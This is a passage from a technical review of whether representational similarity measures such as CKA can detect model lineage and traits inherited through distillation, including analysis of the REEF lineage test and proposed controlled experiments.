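| RSA | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.23 | 0.39 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | Not reported | −0.33 | Not reported |
| AD-CKA | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| AD-DistCorr | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

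CKA tracks differences in outputs moderately well in both models, but for BERT it does not track differences in accuracy. Accuracy is the cruder target, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. PWCCA did worse than chance on BERT, where the pairs it scored as more alike tended to differ more in their outputs. It had done slightly better than the other measures on the misleading sentence pairs, so a measure that does well on one behaviour may not do well on another.

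The new measures did much better on SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, but worse than CKA on BERT's outputs. AD-CKA also did better on the set where every earlier measure had failed, reaching 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numerical reasoning. However, layers spread through the network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for outputs, so an auditor would need to know in advance which layers suit the behaviour being tested.

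Another ReSi test comes closer to detecting a trait. Klabunde and colleagues trained models on data containing an artificial clue that gave away the correct answer, and varied how reliable the clue was between groups of models. Models in the same group depend on the clue to the same degree, so a good measure should give a pair from the same group a higher score than a pair from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the groups, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier but 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64.

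### Different scores for the same function

A score can also change when behaviour does not. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can fall almost to zero when the activations for some of the inputs shift together.

Suppose that a layer's activations form a single cloud of points, and some of those points move a long way in one direction. The gap between the two groups now accounts for most of the variance and dominates CKA. The original activations have no such gap, so their CKA with the shifted activations is low. But if the next layer's weights give that direction no influence, the network's outputs don't change at all.

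As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

*ρ/(1 − ρ) × (|m|²/q) × √D*

Here *ρ* is the share of inputs that stay in place, *m* is their mean activation, *q* is the average squared length of all the activations, and *D* is the effective number of directions. The formula assumes centred activations, so it also covers a single outlier, because moving one input away from the rest is then equivalent to moving the rest away from it. With 200 probe inputs, 20 effective directions and an outlier whose activation was of typical length before it moved, the limit is √20/199, or about 0.02. One extreme input could therefore make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated.

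Davari and colleagues altered an image classifier's activations by moving those for one class of images away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from either set.

They also trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original network's. They made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the original 85.9%. Training the network to raise the similarity between all layers shifted part of one class away from the rest, much as the theory describes.

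High scores can be equally misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different.

This is a problem for lineage tests, because a developer could try to lower a copy's score without damaging the copy. The experiments with chosen scores compared layers within one network, so they do not prove that this would work against REEF. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a closer case, in which language models trained to have low CKA with each other still produced very similar outputs. REEF's developers found that evading their test ruined the model, but they did not directly penalise the similarity of hidden activations.

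### Why function does not determine representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every optimal solution for a network with two linear layers. The next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, as Raghu and colleagues had pointed out. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs on the training data. They did something similar with a nonlinear digit classifier without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

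The one exception is networks that solve the task while minimising the damage from small random errors in their weights. Their hidden activations and output weights must be as small as possible overall. All such networks have the same dot products between the hidden activations for each pair of inputs, so linear CKA between any two of them is 1. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data has this effect.

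Ordinary training often favours small weights, which may be why separately trained networks resemble each other as much as they do. But a developer who wants to disguise a copy has no reason to keep the weights small.

Even in this exceptional case, equal representations do not imply equal functions. When the training inputs are linearly independent, the shared table is

*(YYᵀ)^½*

where *Y* holds the correct outputs, with one row per input. Replacing *Y* with −*Y* leaves the table unchanged. Two networks could therefore have a CKA of 1 and give opposite outputs on every training input, because the difference lies entirely in the output weights. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows that RSA and SVCCA share this limitation with CKA, since all three depend only on representations.

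In language models, the output probabilities constrain the last hidden layer somewhat more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each possible answer by the dot product of the last layer's activations with a vector for that answer. Under a mild condition, if two such models give identical probabilities on every input, their activations differ only by an invertible linear map. CCA would then be 1, but linear CKA could still be below 1.

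Two models can produce nearly identical probabilities and still have very different activations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose outputs have a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) close to zero, but whose activations are far from linearly related. Both models put nearly all the probability on the same answer. They divide the rest differently among the unlikely answers, but so little probability is left that this barely affects the divergence. Distillation often minimises this divergence, so even a student that imitates its teacher very closely need not have similar activations.

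### Language models that agree in representation and disagree in answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this separation. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models and based most of their results on 91 model pairs. In the middle layers, average CKA was 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Models were also more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830).

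Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it separately.

The scores were calculated with ordinary CKA, which gives values that are too high when there are few inputs. This bias probably doesn't explain the effect of difficulty, because the hard and easy groups were nearly the same size (201 and 224 problems). But the number of problems with matching answers varied between pairs, so sample size could account for some of the gap between 0.951 and 0.906.

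Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that models process a problem similarly but produce their answers differently. If so, a score from a middle layer, such as REEF's, would mostly reflect how the models process the input. However, another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

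Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that whole-layer measures gave two models higher similarity scores on ImageNet pictures where their predictions differed than on pictures where they agreed. Only Jaccard similarity gave slightly lower scores when the predictions differed.

There is also evidence that CKA predicts some behaviour across unrelated models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 language models play games in pairs. In one game, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Similar pairs also cooperated better in other games and wrote less original stories. These effects remained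 after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance.

The 276 pairs include each model paired with itself, so the highest similarity scores come from comparing identical models. Similarity in the early layers had the strongest association with the results, which the researchers think may be because the models represent words similarly. CKA might therefore help to predict whether models can use each other's hints, but that would not show that they share a particular bias.

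### One score for lineage and behaviour

A good lineage test gives the same result however a developer modifies a copied model. The REEF paper therefore counts Llemma's near-perfect similarity to Llama-2-7B as a success, even though further training had made Llemma a specialist mathematics model. The more stable a score is under fine-tuning, the less it can show about how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

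The two aims are compatible in principle, since a measure could score every derived model above 0.99 and still rank them correctly by how much their behaviour had changed. REEF's scores show little sign of such a ranking. For the six fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of further training is only −0.31. The finance model, which had the least further training, scored slightly lower than Llemma, which had the most. However, six models is a very small sample, and the amount of training is a crude proxy for behavioural change.

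Experiments on models with a common base are more encouraging. CKA's correlation with behavioural differences was 0.46 for the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT and 0.52 for the outputs of the SmolLM2 models. The small differences in score within a family therefore contain some information about behaviour.

When Ding and colleagues varied the base as well, the correlation fell to 0.23 and 0.12. Differences between bases, which a lineage test relies on, may have masked the differences in behaviour. But accuracy also varied less in that set, which could also have lowered the correlation. A better experiment would fine-tune several bases to cover the same range of behaviour, then compare the correlation within each base with the correlation across all of them.

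An auditor could use the same measure first to check whether a suspect model belongs to a family, and then to rank it among its relatives. The second step requires relatives whose behaviour is already known, and going by Ding and colleagues' results, it would order two models correctly only about two times in three. An auditor who already has prompts that reveal the behaviour would learn more by running them on the suspect model.

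Separating model families and tracking differences in output may call for different measures. Wu and colleagues found that RSA was the best at separating families of image models, but in SmolLM2 its correlation with output differences was only 0.26, half of CKA's. These results come from different kinds of network, so they are only suggestive.

Learning a map from activations to behaviour would make a comparison more sensitive, but it can obscure which model produced the behaviour. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used 20 vision models to generate artificial judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then fitted a linear map from each model's activations to those judgements. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had produced them gave the best fit less than 80% of the time.

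The remaining option is to keep the measure and change the probe inputs, using a general set to test for lineage and a set that brings out the suspected trait to test for behaviour. The choice of inputs can easily have a larger effect than the behaviour itself. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how well speech models represent the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Trained models beat simple sound features by 0.0545 on average, but changing the set of vowels being compared moved this gap by 0.146.

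## Does distillation itself leave a mark on activations?

Separately trained networks often have similar activations, so a high CKA score between a student and its teacher does not show that distillation made them alike. To isolate the effect of distillation, an auditor needs the difference

*CKA(teacher, distilled student) − CKA(teacher, independent student)*

where the independent student has the same architecture and training data as the distilled one, but no teacher. If the distilled student scored 0.80 and the independent one 0.78, distillation would account for only 0.02. Even that could be chance if independent students with different random seeds varied by as much.

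If the student starts from an existing language model, the control should start from the same checkpoint and train for just as long on text from another source.

### Image classifiers with and without a teacher

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for ImageNet classifiers. They ran 100 photos through each network and computed CKA at seven roughly corresponding points in teacher and student. ResNet50 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks of different depths, while Swin-tiny is an image Transformer.

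| Teacher and student | What the student imitated | CKA with the teacher, compared with an independent student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | Output probabilities | Clearly higher |
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | Activations of a middle layer | Somewhat higher |
| Swin-tiny, ResNet18 | Output probabilities | About the same, and low except at the output |

A sample of 100 photos is small enough to inflate ordinary CKA, but both students have the same architecture, so the inflation should mostly cancel in the difference between their CKA scores. The distilled students also trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 90, which probably matters little.

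The Swin result is a problem for detection. Distillation made that student more accurate, so it had learned something from its teacher, but CKA in the hidden layers did not detect it. Ojha and colleagues think the two architectures are too different to solve the task in the same way internally.

Some behaviour also passed between these architectures. In another experiment, researchers trained teachers on photos with altered colours, so that recolouring a photo rarely changed the answer. The students saw only photos with normal colours. A ResNet50 teacher gave the same answer 92.5% of the time before and after recolouring, and an independent ResNet18 did so 71.3% of the time. A ResNet18 that imitated the teacher's output probabilities reached 82.1%. Students of a teacher without the colour training gained much less, and so did a student trained on softened labels that no teacher had produced.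 The improvement therefore came mainly from what this teacher had learned.

A Swin-tiny teacher also made its ResNet18 student less sensitive to colour, though the effect was smaller than with the ResNet50 teacher. The colour experiment needed specially trained teachers, so its students were probably not the ones in the CKA comparison. Even so, an auditor who finds no rise in CKA between two different architectures cannot rule out that the student inherited a trait.

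Inheritance also seems to be weaker across architectures, so CKA's failure to detect it there is not only due to a lack of sensitivity. Images altered to fool the ResNet50 teacher also fooled the independent ResNet18 44.2% of the time and the distilled ones 48% to 52% of the time. Images altered to fool a Transformer teacher fooled distilled and independent students about equally often.

The choice of test inputs made a large difference in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher trained on greyscale digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students trained only on the greyscale digits. Ojha and colleagues measured how much each student's predictions overlapped with the teacher's on blends of three images.

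| Test images | Independent student | Student trained on the teacher's outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.023 |
| Coloured digits | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.255 |
| Digits on photographs | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.118 |

On greyscale digits, both students agreed with the teacher so often that distillation made little visible difference. On coloured digits, which neither student had trained on, the difference in agreement was about 11 times as large. These figures compare predictions, not activations, but the same may well hold for CKA. If so, an auditor would do better to use probe inputs on which an independent student is likely to differ from the teacher.

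### Language models before distillation

Many language-model students resemble their teachers before distillation begins. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The student's three new teachers, specialists in mathematics, code and logic, came from the same lineage.

Average CKA between the student and each teacher was already 0.987 to 0.992 over the first 25 of the 28 blocks, but 0.886 to 0.930 at the final block. The comparison used 24,568 tokens and each layer has 1,536 neurons, so a shortage of inputs does not explain the high scores.

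Even perfect imitation could therefore have raised CKA by only about 0.01 in most layers, and by 0.07 to 0.11 at the final block.

A second set of teachers left more room for CKA to change. These teachers also used a Qwen architecture, but they had 7 billion parameters and a separate training history. Their baseline CKA with the student was 0.116 to 0.124 at block 13 and 0.536 to 0.635 at the final block. But these baselines depended heavily on a few neurons. When the researchers set the 1% most active neurons in each model to zero (15 in the student and 36 in each teacher), the score at block 13 rose to between 0.430 and 0.451. If distillation changed the size of those few activations, CKA could change a lot for reasons unrelated to any trait.

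Fang and colleagues measured CKA only before training, but they tracked another sign of convergence during training. The student first trained mainly to match the hidden states of its same-lineage teachers in the last three layers. The weight on this objective fell to zero by each teacher's tenth update, after which the student trained only on the teachers' next-token predictions. The mismatch in hidden states had fallen to between 30% and 39% of its initial value by the tenth update, and to between 13% and 19% by the end of training.

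The student's hidden states kept moving towards the teachers' after training stopped rewarding this directly. This suggests that imitating outputs can make a student's last layers more like its teachers' when the models share a lineage. The evidence is weak because the earlier matching of hidden states may have caused the later movement. A student trained only on the teachers' predictions would have been a better test.

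### Training on the teacher's activations

A student trained to reproduce its teacher's activations should show the clearest mark. In *RAPID*, Swift and Psounis (2026) trained two students on text, the teacher's output probabilities and its activations together. Gemma 3 270M was distilled from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

After training, the researchers computed CKA on the last token of 500 mathematics problems. Average CKA with the teacher layers that had served as targets was about 0.90 for Qwen but only 0.37 to 0.38 for Gemma. Unrelated language models often score higher than Gemma did, between 0.6 and 0.8. An auditor using a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the Gemma student, even though it had trained directly on its teacher's activations.

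Neither score shows what the training changed, because there are no scores for the students before distillation. The Gemma student might have started at 0.2, and the Qwen student at 0.9.

The learned linear map that bridges different layer widths also allows a student to meet its target without having activations much like the teacher's. If *H* is the map's trainable matrix and *a_S* is the student's activation, training minimises

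*‖Ha_S − a_T‖²*

where *a_T* is the teacher's activation. The matrix can do part of the work, and the developer discards it after training. It can also stretch some directions more than others, a change that CKA does not ignore. The objective can therefore be low while CKA is well below 1.

Swift and Psounis avoid this by using a fixed random matrix to compress the teacher's activations to the student's width, so that only the student can adapt. If a student with *k* neurons matched the compressed activations exactly, its CKA with the teacher would be roughly

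*1 / √(1 + D/k)*

where *D* is the effective number of directions in the teacher's layer. The Gemma student has 640 neurons per layer, so with 20 effective directions it would score about 0.98. Its actual score of 0.37 suggests that it stayed far from its target, although the average may include pairs of layers that the training did not match. Training was also short, at 40 million tokens.

Training a student to match a teacher's activations does not guarantee that it gains the teacher's abilities. Fang and colleagues rated students on a scale where 0 is the student before training and 1 is the best teacher on each benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter teachers, a student trained only on final-layer activations scored −0.05, slightly worse than before training. One trained only on predictions scored 0.16, and one trained on both scored 0.26. With the same-lineage teachers, students trained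 only on activations did much better, scoring 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.90 for predictions alone.

### CKA as the training objective

Some developers train students to maximise CKA itself. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, added the following penalty at pairs of teacher and student layers:

*1 − √CKA(teacher, student)*

A penalty based on CKA needs no trainable matrix, because CKA can compare layers of different widths. The smallest translation student, with 122 million parameters, scored 18.7 with the penalty for English to Romanian on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Otherwise similar students scored 8.8 without any matching of hidden layers and 8.0 with a trainable matrix. The teacher, which was five times as large, scored 27.0.

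With this kind of training, a high CKA score mainly shows that the developer met the training target. If the auditor computes the score on new inputs and compares it with a suitable control, it is good evidence that the student learned from that teacher, but it is not evidence that the student inherited a particular trait. Dasgupta and Cohn tested summarisation, translation and text classification, not preferences or biases.

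The penalty may do little to transfer a small trait. In the two-feature example, a student that missed the owl feature would incur a penalty of only 0.00005, so training would put almost no pressure on it to learn that feature. The penalty is also unaffected by rotations, so it does not ensure that the student's output weights can use what its hidden layers contain.

The teacher's output probabilities may be a more important channel for traits. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from photographs of faces, using data that made it less accurate for one racial group. A student trained independently on more suitable data was about equally accurate for all groups. Another student trained on the same data as the first student but also imitated the teacher's probabilities. It was more accurate overall, but its accuracy improved less for the group the teacher classified poorly.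 It had acquired some of the teacher's bias, even though no training objective matched its hidden layers to the teacher's.

A direct test would train two sets of students, one with the CKA penalty and one without, on the outputs of a teacher with a known bias. If the penalty raised CKA but left the bias unchanged, the score would be useless as a test for that bias.

### Copied layers in DistilGPT2

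Distilled models sometimes start with part of the teacher's weights, which makes it harder to tell what distillation did. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. They looked for the parts of each model that continue number sequences such as "1, 2, 3".

Most of these parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers disabled each head and measured how far the model's preference for the correct number fell. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

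| Function | Teacher's head | Student's head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

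The student does the task in much the same way as the teacher but depends more on each attention head. Haskins and Adams attribute this greater dependence to compression, since the smaller model has fewer spare components that could take over.

The student probably began with copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, which may also help explain the resemblance. In all three matched pairs, the student's head has the same number as the teacher's. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and each layer has 12, so the probability that all three numbers would agree by chance is 1 in 1,728. Dasgupta and Cohn note that the developers of DistilBERT, a similar student from the same company, copied every other layer from its teacher. The head that DistilGPT2 lacks may simply have been in a layer that wasn't copied.

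Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score. It matches each teacher component *c* with the most similar student component *c′* and averages

*S(c, c′) × (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|)*

where *S* is the similarity of their activations and *I* is each component's importance to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945, compared with 0.765 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT. But DistilBERT is a poor control, because it reads text in both directions and learned a different task. A six-layer GPT-2 trained on the same text without a teacher would show how much of the 0.945 to expect anyway. A second control that started with the copied layers would separate the effect of copying from that of distillation.

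### FuseLLM and the limits on movement

FuseLLM-7B is a more useful case because it has both kinds of inheritance. It starts from the weights of Llama-2-7B and trains on the combined output probabilities of three models: Llama-2-7B itself, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. In the REEF experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured its CKA as 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT.

They count all three as successful identifications. The first clearly reflects the shared weights, but the other two are within the range for unrelated models. The score of 0.9996 also limits how much distillation can have contributed to the other two.

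To see why, write each model's centred table of dot products as one long list of numbers, scaled to length 1. CKA between two models is then the dot product of their lists. Let *b* be the list for the base model, *s* for the student and *t* for a teacher. The change in the score with the teacher is

*s · t − b · t = (s − b) · t*

Since *t* has length 1, this change cannot be larger than the length of *s − b*, which is

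*√(2 − 2 s · b)*

For FuseLLM, *s · b* is 0.9996, so the limit is 0.028. The original Llama-2-7B must therefore score between 0.64 and 0.70 with OpenLLaMA, and between 0.59 and 0.65 with MPT, on the same inputs and at the same layer. At most 0.028 of either of FuseLLM's scores can come from its training.

This is hard to reconcile with REEF's separate finding that Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA have low similarity. Either the two tests used different settings or one of the results is wrong.

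The same limit applies to any student that stays close to its base. The six fine-tuned derivatives in the REEF experiments all scored at least 0.9947 with Llama-2-7B, so none of them could have moved more than about 0.10 towards any teacher.

REEF's results for a second fused model, FuseChat-7B, are not usable as evidence. The 2024 preprint gives scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 between FuseChat-7B and three of its source models. The same table gives identical scores for the three larger pruned Sheared-LLaMA models, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The preprint's discussion of pruning also mentions 0.9278, so the copying error is probably in the FuseChat row.

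### Which routes leave a detectable mark

Reused weights leave the clearest mark on activations. When a student and its teacher share a base model, that base accounts for nearly all the similarity between them, so an auditor would need the student's checkpoint from before distillation and a control student to have any chance of detecting what distillation added.

When the student and teacher have different bases, whether distillation leaves a mark seems to depend on how freely the student can change. ResNet18 students moved measurably towards a ResNet50 teacher during training on ImageNet, but FuseLLM, which was already a trained language model when distillation began, could hardly move. A difference in architecture can hide the mark even when the student can change freely, as it did with Swin-tiny.

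Activation matching should leave a mark if the training succeeds. The Gemma result shows that a low score does not rule it out.

The language-model results above lack the controlled comparison that Ojha and colleagues made for image classifiers. A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Take two copies of a language model and give one of them a trait, such as a political bias.
2. Choose several base models, including the teachers' own. From each, train one group of students on the outputs of the biased teacher, a second on the outputs of the unbiased teacher, and a third on similar text that neither teacher wrote.
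3. Measure each student's debiased CKA with the biased teacher before and after training, using both general probe inputs and inputs that bring out the bias.
4. Measure the bias itself in every student, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

Comparing the first and third groups would show whether distillation leaves a mark, and comparing the first and second would show whether any part of that mark is specific to the bias. If the difference in either comparison were no larger than the variation between seeds, an auditor could not use whole-layer CKA to detect that kind of inheritance.
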